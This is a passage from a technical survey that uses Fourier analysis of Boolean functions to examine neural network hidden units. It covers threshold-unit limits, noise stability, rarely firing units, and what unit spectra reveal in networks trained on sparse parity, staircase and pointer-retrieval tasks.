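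Low-degree concentration means that a low-degree polynomial approximates the unit, with a mean squared error equal to the Fourier weight of the omitted terms. Zhao cautions that this is a property of the function under a particular input distribution, not of how a particular network represents it.

Low degree also limits how many bits a ±1-valued unit can depend on. O'Donnell proves that a unit with no weight above degree k depends on at most k·2ᵏ⁻¹ bits, which is 12 bits for degree 3. If nearly all the weight is at degree 1, Friedgut, Kalai and Naor show that the unit is nearly a copy of one bit or its negation. Neither result carries over to real-valued units, because the sum of n bits has all its weight at degree 1 but depends on all n bits.

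### What a single threshold unit cannot compute

A threshold unit outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and −1 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use other nonlinearities, but whether a first-layer ReLU unit is active is a threshold function of the input bits.

If a bit's weight is positive, raising the bit can never turn a threshold unit off, so each bit's influence equals the size of its single-bit coefficient. We can assume for simplicity that all the weights are positive. The total influence is then the average of h(x)·(x₁ + … + xₙ). Because h is always ±1, this can't exceed the average of |x₁ + … + xₙ|, which is about 0.8√n. Majority reaches this maximum. On 100 bits, no threshold unit has a total influence above 7.96, whereas the parity of all 100 bits has a total influence of 100.

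A threshold unit's noise sensitivity has a similar limit. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm showed in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* that it is at most a constant times δ^¼, for any weights and any number of bits. Peres improved this bound to 2√δ in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* and showed that the exponent ½ is the best possible.

Peres's proof splits the bits at random into m groups, with m about 1/δ, so that flipping one whole group amounts to noise at rate δ. With the threshold at zero, the flip can change the output only if that group's weighted sum outweighs all the others combined, in which case it must have had the same sign as the total. The chance of a change therefore depends on how much more often than half the time a group's sign matches the total's. The groups' signs behave like m coin tosses, which typically give about √m more of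 one result than the other. Averaged over the m groups, that surplus is about 1/√m, or √δ.

Majority is the threshold unit with the highest total influence, but it is not the least stable at every noise rate. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) lists the conjecture that it is, and *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (Jain, 2017) refutes it with a five-bit threshold unit in which two inputs have weight 2 and three have weight 1. This unit's degree-1 Fourier weight is 0.6875, compared with 0.703 for the ordinary majority, so it is slightly less stable when the noise is heavy. The exception makes little practical difference, because for light noise Peres's sharper estimate is already within about 25% of the value for majority.

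In a threshold unit, the coefficient on a set is never larger in size than the coefficient on any single bit in that set. Together with the argument about total influence, this means that the correlation between a threshold unit and a parity of k bits is at most about 0.8/√k. For 15 bits the maximum is 0.21, which majority attains. A first-layer threshold unit can therefore agree with a 15-bit parity on at most about 60% of inputs, and with a 100-bit parity on at most about 54%. These limits hold for any weights, whatever task the network learned and however long it trained. A first-layer ReLU unit can't be a parity of two or more bits either, because it too responds to each bit in only one direction.

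A whole layer isn't limited in this way. Two ReLU units were enough for XOR, and Awasthi and colleagues note that a single hidden layer of s ReLU units can compute parities of up to s bits. Flipping a bit can change a function of several threshold units only if it changes at least one of them, so the function's total influence is at most the sum of theirs. The parity of 100 bits therefore needs at least thirteen first-layer threshold units. A researcher inspecting them one at a time would find no unit that resembled the parity, even if the network computed it perfectly. So a lack of high-degree weight in first-layer units is weak evidence about what a parity-trained network has learned.

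### Units that rarely fire

The AND of 10 bits looks like a constant by all three raw measures. With outputs written as ±1, it is −1 on all but one of its 1,024 inputs. Its raw total influence is about 0.02, its output almost never changes under noise, and the empty set's coefficient accounts for 99.6% of the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients.

Dividing by the variance, which is only 0.0039, gives a very different result: a mean degree of 5.0, about half the number of bits, because the 1,023 non-empty sets all have coefficients of the same size. The unit is also fragile when it is on, which is the one case that matters. If each bit then flips with probability 0.1, the unit stays on only 35% of the time.

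Friedgut's theorem doesn't help here, because a constant function already agrees with the unit on 99.9% of inputs. *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube with small edge boundary* (2016) accordingly presents the theorem as a result about functions whose firing rate is not close to 0 or 1.

Normalising makes rare units visible, but it creates a problem of its own. Let α be the share of inputs on which a ±1-valued unit takes its rarer value. O'Donnell gives a lower bound of 2α·log₂(1/α) on the total influence. Dividing by the variance, 4α(1 − α), turns this into

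mean degree ≥ log₂(1/α) / (2(1 − α)).

A two-valued unit that fires on 1% of inputs has a mean degree of at least 3.4 whatever function it computes, and the AND of 10 bits has exactly the minimum mean degree for its firing rate. Ranking units by mean degree may therefore mostly reflect how rarely they fire, rather than how complex they are. Awasthi and colleagues use a bound by Kane which implies that a threshold unit on n bits with a low firing rate α has a mean degree of at most a constant times √(n·log(1/α)). Units that fire rarely are probably common in practice, since the same paper reports that a single input often activates as few as 3% of the units in a layer of a large transformer.

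Sampling can miss these units altogether. An AND of 20 bits fires on one uniform input in 1,048,576. The 13,859 random strings that were enough for all the low-degree coefficients of a 100-bit unit would miss it 98.7% of the time, and the unit would look dead. Seeing it fire with 99% confidence takes about 4.8 million strings. Also testing each string with each bit flipped doesn't help, because it makes seeing the unit fire about 21 times likelier but requires 21 times as many runs.

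The training data may contain the event far more often than uniform strings do, in which case running the network on the data would reveal the unit immediately. But the bits of real data are rarely independent, and without independence the parities are generally no longer orthonormal, so the spectral formulas no longer hold as they stand. Before interpreting any spectrum, it is sensible to run the network on both uniform strings and training data and list the units that fire only on the training data.

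### Are trained units more stable than random ones?

Untrained networks often have low noise sensitivity and most of their Fourier weight at low degree, so these properties in a trained unit are not enough to show that training produced a simple feature.

Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, analyse networks of sign units with random Gaussian weights and no biases. They prove that such a network is noise-stable as its width grows if its depth stays fixed and the function that reads off its last layer is also noise-stable. By contrast, if a Boolean function's value on each input is set by an independent coin toss, flipping even one bit of the input changes the value half the time.

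Their proof also gives a baseline for individual hidden units. If a share v of a layer's units differ between an input and its noisy copy, each unit in the next layer differs with probability

(2/π)·arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

With 1% noise in the input, units in the first five layers of a wide, untrained network have noise sensitivities of about 6%, 16%, 26%, 34% and 40%. Compared with these values, a trained sign unit with a noise sensitivity of 16% would be rather sensitive for the first layer, typical for the second and rather stable for the fifth.

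These random networks, whose weights are independent, become extremely noise-sensitive as depth grows along with width. But if correlations among the weights approach 1 fast enough as the width grows, even deep networks are stable. Jonasson and colleagues include such correlations because training makes weights depend on one another, though they don't expect real training to produce this particular pattern. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional model whose filters take majority votes is stable when the filter moves one position at a time but noise-sensitive when it moves two or more.

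Similar results hold for other kinds of unit. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* proves that wide, untrained spiking networks usually keep their output when about √n of n input bits flip, and that their spectra concentrate on low degrees. It also cites a result by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd that in random ReLU networks, the nearest input with a different classification is typically about √n bit flips away, up to a logarithmic factor.

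The spiking-network paper also measures how training affects noise sensitivity. It trained three-layer networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to 98% training accuracy, then flipped random pixels in the test images and counted how often the output changed. The trained networks were clearly less sensitive than a baseline of ten networks with random weights. The reduction was smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs on which the network reached only 84% training accuracy. Training therefore made already stable networks more stable in these experiments. But the experiments tested the output of whole networks near real images, and hidden units could behave differently on uniformly random strings.

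A trained unit's measures are therefore hard to interpret without the same measures from an untrained copy of the network. The units compared should be in the same layer, because noise sensitivity changes so much with depth, and should have similar firing rates, because rare firing by itself raises the mean degree. Many networks start with all biases at zero, so their untrained units fire on about half of all inputs. If training makes the units selective, the baseline needs random weights with biases adjusted to match the trained firing rates. Otherwise the comparison would not separate a change in how often the units fire from a change in what they compute.

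## What do the spectra show in networks trained on parity?

Parity is a good test because its spectrum is as simple as possible, with a coefficient of 1 on the set of relevant bits and 0 on every other set. If a network computes a parity exactly, its output must have this spectrum. The hidden units can have quite different spectra, and in a ReLU network with a single hidden layer they must.

### Three units that compute x₁x₂x₃

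Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and take the hidden units

A = ReLU(s + 3), B = ReLU(s + 1), C = ReLU(s − 1),

with the output −1 + A − 2B + 2C. The sum s has only four possible values, so a short table covers all eight inputs.

| s | Number of inputs | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

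The output is +1 when an even number of bits are −1, so it equals x₁x₂x₃ on every input.

The spectra follow from averaging each unit's activation against each parity, as before. Unit A never receives a negative sum, so its ReLU does nothing and A = 3 + s. For B, the coefficient on x₁x₂x₃ is (4 − 2 − 2 − 2)/8 = −0.25. C is non-zero on a single input, where its value is 2, so all eight of its coefficients are 2/8. In full:

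A = 3 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)
B = 1.25 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.25(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 0.25x₁x₂x₃
C = 0.25 + 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.25(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 0.25x₁x₂x₃

| | Variance | Share of variance on x₁x₂x₃ | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0% | 1.00 |
| B | 1.94 | 3.2% | 1.16 |
| C | 0.44 | 14.3% | 1.71 |
| Output | 1 | 100% | 3 |

The readout removes everything except the parity. Each single bit gets 1 from A, −1.5 from −2B and 0.5 from 2C, which sum to zero. Each pair gets −0.5 from −2B and 0.5 from 2C, which also sum to zero. For x₁x₂x₃, −2B and 2C each contribute 0.5, for a total of 1. B's contribution is positive because its coefficient and its outgoing weight are both negative.

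The parity accounts for only 2.3% of the variance across the whole layer. Someone who looked at the units one at a time would describe them as counting the +1s, with mild interactions. That description is accurate for each unit but leaves out the parity, which the layer as a whole computes and a linear probe would readily detect.

No choice of weights avoids this in a single hidden layer. A first-layer ReLU unit, like a threshold unit, responds to each bit in only one direction, so its coefficient on a set of bits is never larger in size than its coefficient on any single bit in that set. The coefficients on the k individual bits are therefore each at least as large as the coefficient on their parity, and the parity accounts for at most 1/(k + 1) of the unit's variance. The limit is 25% for three bits and 9% for ten.

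Two networks can also do the same computation with different hidden units. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) gives a network for the same parity that uses B, C, a constant unit and ReLU(−s − 1). Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, ReLU(−s − 1) equals B − s − 1, and substituting this turns that network into the one above. But ReLU(−s − 1) is non-zero only when all three bits are −1, so 14.3% of its variance is on the parity, whereas A, which it replaces, has none there.

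### The same function in a deeper network

A single unit in a later layer can compute a parity. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) constructs an exact parity of r bits from layers at most two units wide, with a depth of twice log₂ r, rounded up. The construction repeatedly applies a triangle-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its input interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU units followed by a third compute one triangle.

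For four bits, start with the fraction of bits that are −1, which is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. One triangle turns these five values into 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, and a second turns them into 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The final unit is 1 exactly when the number of −1s is odd. Working out the spectra gives:

| | Share of variance on the four-bit parity | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of −1s | 0% | 1 |
| After one triangle | 14.3% | 2.29 |
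| After two triangles | 100% | 4 |

In this network, analyzing the units one at a time works well. Their Fourier degree rises from layer to layer, and the last unit clearly computes parity.

Transformers can also compute a parity in steps by writing down intermediate results. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* that a one-layer transformer can learn a k-bit parity as a chain of two-bit parities if it gets feedback on each step. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the gradient contains little information about which bits matter.

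### The Fourier gap

These constructions show what weights could compute a parity, but gradient descent has to find such weights, starting with no information about which bits are relevant. The standard test is *sparse parity*, where the input is n random bits and the label is the parity of a fixed set of k of them. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess that includes only two of the three relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance.

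In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network learn sparse parities with ordinary training. They tried 15 configurations, mostly small ReLU or polynomial networks, on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with the parity depending on two to four of the bits. For every combination of configuration, input length and number of relevant bits, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached 100% accuracy at one or more learning rates. In most runs, performance stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly.

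Their explanation uses the spectrum of a hidden unit's derivative. Suppose the network is a single unit ReLU(w·x), trained to correlate with the label y = χ_S(x). The derivative of the ReLU is a step function g(x), equal to 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. On average, the training step pushes the weight on bit i in proportion to

E[χ_S(x) · xᵢ · g(x)].

If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels the copy of itself inside χ_S and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, so entry i of the gradient is the Fourier coefficient of g on S without bit i. If bit i is irrelevant, xᵢ joins the product and makes a parity of k + 1 bits, so the entry is the coefficient on S with bit i added. If the coefficients on the smaller sets are larger, a gradient step changes the weights on the relevant bits more. Barak and colleagues say that g has a *Fourier gap* of γ at S if every coefficient on S with one bit removed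 is at least γ larger in absolute value than every coefficient on S with one bit added.

When all the weights start at 1 and there is no bias, g is a majority vote written with 0s and 1s, and its coefficients have exact formulas. For 15 input bits they give the following pushes:

| Relevant bits | Bias | Push on each relevant bit | Push on each irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.0081 |
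| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.0131 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

The second row is zero because a majority vote has no coefficients on sets of two or four bits. Adding a bias breaks the symmetry that makes these coefficients zero, and Barak and colleagues report that without a bias, some of their set-ups fail for odd k.

The gap shrinks quickly as inputs get longer. For majority, it is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). With 51 bits, four of them relevant, the push on a relevant bit is 0.00115, and the sampling noise in the gradient falls to that size only when the gradient is averaged over about 380,000 examples.

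The unit's own spectrum does not show this. At the start of training, the unit ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₅) has coefficients of the same size on all 1,365 sets of four bits, each holding about 0.0013% of its variance, so the set that determines the label does not stand out. A Fourier gap indicates which bits the unit can learn about next. A majority-like unit has a gap for every possible target of suitable size, so a gap is not evidence that the unit already represents any of them.

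The starting weights matter much more for large parities. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a threshold unit with random Gaussian weights has a squared coefficient on a set S that averages less than 6·exp(−|S|/4). For a parity of 100 bits, the typical coefficient is below 0.00001, whereas majority's coefficient, on the same 0-to-1 scale, is about 0.04. The paper shows that gradient descent with Gaussian noise therefore gets almost no signal from a large parity, even though the network has enough units to express it.

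In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024), Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove a contrasting result for the parity of all d input bits. If each incoming weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, a two-layer ReLU network learns this parity in a number of steps polynomial in d. With Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent on the same architecture does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

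In one version of the positive result, the hidden layer keeps its random signs and training changes only the output weights. A single step of gradient descent produces a perfect classifier if there are on the order of d⁴ ReLU units. The hidden layer is fixed, so its units have the same spectra before and after training. For 100 bits with no biases, the parity accounts for only about 0.005% of each unit's variance, both when the network performs at chance and when it makes no mistakes.

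### Progress behind a flat accuracy curve

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training wanders at random during the long plateaus until it happens on the right set of bits. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of their million runs did. Repeated runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even with different data. Networks with up to three million units were not proportionally faster, though they should have been if each unit were searching separately.

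The weights on the relevant bits grew steadily during the plateau, and the loss began to improve only once they had overtaken all the weights on irrelevant bits. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose in a way that random drift could not explain. For a single unit with a sine activation, the Fourier gap was computed exactly at successive points in training. It started out positive, though somewhat smaller than the majority function's, and grew as training went on.

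A simplified architecture allows an exact calculation. It divides the input into k groups of bits with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums together. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of at least 3, training spends a fraction of its time approaching 1 with an error of 49% or more as the groups get larger. On average, the gradient changes only the relevant weights, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three groups of 100 bits and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weight at time t is 1/(1 − t), which gives:

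| Time t | Relevant weight | Relevant bit's share of each sum's variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 3.9% | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 13.9% | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.97 | 30 | 90% | 99.6% |

Three quarters of the way through training, accuracy has risen by only 1.5 points, but the relevant bit's share of the variance has grown fourteenfold. Influence would show this progress clearly, but mean degree would not, because each hidden unit here is a weighted sum and so has a mean degree of exactly 1 throughout.

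Hidden progress of this kind does not always occur. With enough units and large batches, Barak and colleagues' polynomial networks improved steadily, without a plateau. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted several progress measures to a related task, deciding whether two integers are both even or both odd. A restricted version of the loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. A measure of feature amplification changed around the same time as the test loss, and the movement of the weights levelled off early in training. A measure that gives early warning on sparse parity may therefore give very little on a similar-sounding task.

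### Dense and sparse subnetworks

When the training set is small and the network is trained on it many times, the plateau takes a different form. The network first fits its training examples perfectly while its accuracy on new ones stays at chance. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, a pattern known as *grokking*. Merrill and colleagues studied grokking with 40-bit inputs, three relevant bits, 1,000 training examples and a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. They trained the network with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

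To find out which units mattered, they removed units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and stopped just before any prediction on a given set of inputs changed. The remaining units formed the active subnetwork. This subnetwork was dense while the network was only fitting its training data. It shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped, and in five runs it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units.

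Until slightly before the jump, the average weight size of those few units matched that of the other units. Their weights then grew rapidly while the others' decayed. By the end of the transition, these units alone reproduced the full network's test predictions. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks.

The parity experiments show only what the dense subnetwork does not compute. If a network's output is ±1, its accuracy on random strings equals (1 + c)/2, where c is the output's Fourier coefficient on the relevant set. Accuracy near 50% therefore means that c is near zero, although with 100 test strings the standard error on c is about 0.1. Merrill and colleagues argue that the dense subnetwork is not purely memorising, but their evidence comes from transformers trained on arithmetic. Before grokking, a transformer trained on addition could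 already answer a + b if b + a was in its training data.

Based on the sparse subnetwork's size, Merrill and colleagues suggest that the trained networks use one of two designs for computing three-bit parity. The first has eight units, each computing an AND for one of the eight combinations of the relevant bits. The second, which they also found, needs only six units. In the eight-unit design, every unit would have 14.3% of its variance on the parity and a mean degree of 1.71. In the six-unit design, four units would have those same values, while the other two would have only 1.6% on the parity and a mean degree of 1.33. Unit counts alone are fairly weak evidence for either design, but measuring the units' spectra would test the proposal directly.

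For one kind of network, theory already gives the final spectra. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) considers hidden units that raise their weighted sum to the power k, where k is also the number of relevant bits. It proves that if the network separates the two classes by the largest possible margin for its weight size, every active unit has equal-sized weights on exactly the relevant bits. Networks trained with matching regularisation came close to this solution. For k = 3, with all three signs positive, each unit is proportional to

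(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ = 7(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 6x₁x₂x₃,

so the parity has 19.7% of the variance. Four such units with different signs are enough for the single-bit terms to cancel. For k = 2, the unit is (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, which is pure parity plus a constant. For k = 4, the share falls to 8.6%. All these networks compute their parities perfectly, so a unit's parity share says more about the activation function and the number of bits than about how well the network has learned.

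The wait before grokking also depends on the optimiser. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that ordinary gradient descent stays on a long plateau when learning sparse parities with two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. The paper's method shortens the plateau by changing how the gradient updates the hidden weights.

### Trading width for precision

A small network can represent a parity once the relevant bits are known. A single hidden layer with one ReLU unit per relevant bit is enough. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) shows that three layers of sigmoid units can compute the parity of n bits with a number of connections proportional to n, whereas the number must grow faster than n for threshold units at any fixed depth.

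Discovering the relevant bits can take far more. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure the resources with *effective width*, the number of dimensions it takes to approximate all the hidden units' activations to a given accuracy. A thousand units that all do nearly the same thing have a small effective width. In their model, the learner sees each entry of the gradient with an error of up to τ. To find k relevant bits among D, the effective width at the start of training has to be roughly

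D^(k−1) · τ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. This result disregards the signs of the weights, which make no difference to how strongly a unit responds to a parity. Their more general lower bound, which counts units with different signs separately, is weaker by a factor of D.

The trade-off comes from the Fourier gap. A unit that sums all D bits covers every target, but its relevant coefficients are tiny. A unit that sums a smaller pool of m bits has larger coefficients, proportional to m^(−(k−1)/2), but it helps only if its pool contains k − 1 of the relevant bits. With three relevant bits out of 100, pools of ten give a signal about ten times stronger than a sum over all the bits, but the network needs on the order of a hundred times as many units to ensure that suitable pools exist. If averaging over N fresh examples reduces the gradient's error to about 1/√N, the stronger signal also reduces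 the number of examples needed to about a hundredth.

The bounds concern a stylised learner, so Singh and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on parity tasks with three relevant bits and inputs of 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits. They estimated the effective width at each training step and summed the estimates until the network had learned the task. When they divided these totals by D², the results for different input lengths roughly coincided, as predicted. The width at any one moment was less informative because it depended strongly on the size of the starting weights, and some successful runs showed little or no temporary increase.

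With ten-bit inputs, wider networks fit their training data faster, but beyond a certain width, further increases did not shorten the time to generalise. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output layer may fit the training examples so quickly that it leaves little error for the hidden units to learn from.

### What would unit spectra show during training?

Spectral measurements of the units in Merrill and colleagues' 40-bit network should be almost uninformative at the start of training. With random weights, the three relevant bits account on average for 3/40 (7.5%) of a unit's total influence. If the biases are zero, the coefficient on every three-bit parity is exactly zero, because a ReLU without a bias has no odd-degree terms except those on single bits.

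The units' spectra are hard to predict while the network is fitting its training data. A unit that helps to fit 1,000 random strings probably depends on many of the 40 bits, but the published weight sizes aren't enough to confirm this. In the units that later form the sparse subnetwork, influence might already be shifting towards the relevant bits, as in Barak and colleagues' experiments, or it might shift only when those units' weights start to grow. Measuring each bit's influence on these units would show which happens.

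After the transition, nearly all the influence in the surviving units should be on the three relevant bits. If Merrill and colleagues are right about the design, the units' parity share should have risen from near zero to between 1.6% and 14.3%. It cannot exceed 25%. Mean degree would be a poor guide because it could fall or rise, from about 1.47 for a wide random unit with no bias to either 1.33 or 1.71, depending on the unit.

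Normalising by variance hides the clearest sign of the transition, which is that a few units grow while the rest shrink. A unit that shrinks without changing shape keeps the same normalised spectrum. A better measure is the variance of the product of the unit's activation and its outgoing weight. Like normalising, this removes the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit, but it still reflects any decline in the unit's influence on the output.

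Researchers have made parts of this measurement. Barak and colleagues computed exact Fourier coefficients by running through every input, for 15 bits in their ReLU experiments, but only for the units' derivatives. Singh and colleagues came closer by expanding every hidden unit's activation in parities throughout training, which they did to estimate effective width. They reduced the expansions to a single number per training step and did not report degree weights, influences or the share on the target parity. A low width estimate shows that the units have a compact description, but a high one may only mean that the estimation method is loose.

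Work on modular addition has gone further with the corresponding wave-based Fourier analysis. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) computed spectra for the embeddings, hidden states and output weights of a trained recurrent network and found that a few frequencies dominated each. It then removed individual frequencies and measured the change in accuracy to test whether the network uses them.

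The equivalent for sparse parity would take little computation. Estimating the influence of all 40 bits on all 1,000 hidden units from 10,000 random strings takes 410,000 runs of the network per checkpoint. These runs also give each unit's coefficient on the known target set, with a standard error of about 1% of the unit's root-mean-square activation.

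## What do they show for other known Boolean targets?

A parity has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient. When a target has several, we can also ask which one a network learns first and whether its hidden units keep the parts of a formula separate. Most of the evidence concerns the spectrum of the target or of the network's output, and inferring anything about hidden units from either takes extra work.

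### Staircase functions

A staircase function is a sum of parities in which each term adds one bit to the term before, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained a five-layer ReLU network on a ten-step staircase with 30-bit inputs. The network learned it almost perfectly, and the coefficients of its output grew in order of degree. The same architecture, trained with the same settings, made no progress on the staircase's last term alone, which is a ten-bit parity.

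The gradient explains the order. As with a single parity, each term pushes a bit's weight by the Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off function g on the term's other bits. The term x₁ pushes the weight on x₁ by ĝ(∅), the share of inputs on which the unit is active, which is large from the start. The term x₁x₂ pushes the weight on x₂ by ĝ({1}), and x₁x₂x₃ pushes the weight on x₃ by ĝ({1,2}). These two coefficients are small until x₁ and x₂ have a strong effect on whether the unit is active. For a unit with 15 inputs, a bias of −2 and weights of 1 on the remaining bits, the pushes are:

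| Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Push on x₂ from x₁x₂ | Push on x₃ from x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.247 | 0.102 |

The initial push on x₁ is 0.304, so its weight grows first. Its growth quadruples the push on x₂, and once both weights have grown, the push on x₃ is nearly eight times its initial value. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, nothing makes the weight on any of the three bits grow early.

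The terms don't have to form a single chain. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) requires only an ordering in which each term brings in at most one new bit, as in x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The paper proves that, in a standard idealisation of wide two-layer networks, gradient descent can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to the input length only if the target has this property. Almost all targets with the property can be learned this way, but the exceptions include symmetric ones such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so training keeps the matching weights equal, and the network can't learn x₁x₃ without giving x₂x₃ the same coefficient.

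Some targets have terms that add several new bits at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a target's *leap* as the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that with n input bits and a leap of L, training takes on the order of n^(L−1) steps, or n steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof covers a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure. They also ran ordinary training on 100-bit inputs, with a target whose four terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the terms one after another, with a plateau before each new one.

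Total influence and noise stability do not capture this effect. The targets x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ have the same degree weights, so they also have the same total influence, mean degree and noise stability at every noise rate. But their leaps are 1 and 3. With 100 input bits, the conjecture gives on the order of 100 steps for the first and 10,000 for the second. The speed of learning depends on how the sets overlap, which can be read from the full spectrum but not from these summaries.

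### Do hidden units climb the staircase too?

For influence, the theory predicts fairly clearly that first-layer units trained on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ should become sensitive to x₁, then x₂, then x₃. On x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, they should become sensitive only to x₁. *The merged-staircase property* proves that in the idealised limit the weights on x₂ and x₃ stay at zero, because training changes a unit's weight on x₂ only if the unit already responds to x₃, and vice versa.

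It is tempting to expect the units' degrees to rise in the same order, but they need not. Suppose that a unit has no bias, equal weights on the bits it has picked up so far and negligible weights on the rest. Its spectrum then compares with the output's as follows:

| Terms learned | Output's mean degree | Hidden unit | Unit's mean degree | Unit's variance on the newest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
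| x₁ | 1 | ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 100% |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1.5 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.33 | 33% |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | 1.2 | 0% |

The network needs other units, with other biases, to produce the last term, but no first-layer ReLU unit can have more than 25% of its variance on that term. The ranking of the bits can also disappear, since x₁, x₂ and x₃ have influences of 3, 2 and 1 in the target but equal influences in the final unit. Equal weights are a plausible result of training. Abbe and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian case the weights on the relevant bits all end up at about the same size, partly because their training procedure caps them.

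In the same theorem, the weights on irrelevant bits hardly change. Each weight is tiny, but together they can still account for most of a unit's total influence, so a researcher looking for the staircase in hidden units should track each bit's influence separately.

A different architecture gives the opposite result for a target with the same spectrum. The proof in *The staircase property* uses a deep, sparsely connected network whose units square their weighted sums and are trained one at a time. A unit connected to x₁ and x₂ can compute (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1, which equals x₁x₂. Each trained unit either outputs zero or approximates a single term of the target, up to a scale factor. The unit spectra then match the target's term by term, but only because of the architecture and training method.

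### Pointer value retrieval

In pointer value retrieval, the first few bits act as a pointer to a group of other bits, called a window, and the label is a fixed function of the bits in that window. In a four-bit example from Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, the label is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. The expansion is

f(x) = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄,

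so x₃ has an influence of 1 and the other three bits have influences of ½.

Abbe and colleagues first proved a link between noise stability and what gradient descent can learn. For a ±1-valued target that is +1 on half of all inputs, the error, defined as half the mean squared difference from the target, is at least

½ − C · Stab^¼.

An output that is always zero has an error of ½. The factor C increases with the number of training steps and the network's size, and decreases with gradient noise. The theorem pads the input with an equal number of irrelevant bits to prevent the initial weights from encoding the answer.

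Suppose the windows don't overlap and the pointer has three bits. If noise changes the pointer, the label comes from an unrelated window and contributes nothing to the stability on average. The target's stability is therefore (1 − δ)³ times that of the window function. At δ = 0.2, Stab^¼ is about 0.005 if the label is the parity of a 41-bit window and about 0.68 if it is the window's majority vote. The bound can thus rule out fast learning for the parity version. It barely constrains the majority version, though high stability doesn't guarantee that training succeeds.

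Their second result is about a bit that never changes during training. If x₂ is always +1 in the training data, the terms ½x₂x₃ and ½x₃ are equal on every training example, so the network could learn either one or a mixture. Abbe and colleagues proposed that many networks have a *low-degree bias*, meaning they fit the data using terms with fewer variables wherever they can. A network with this bias learns ½x₃ instead of ½x₂x₃, and ½x₁x₃ instead of ½x₁x₂x₃.

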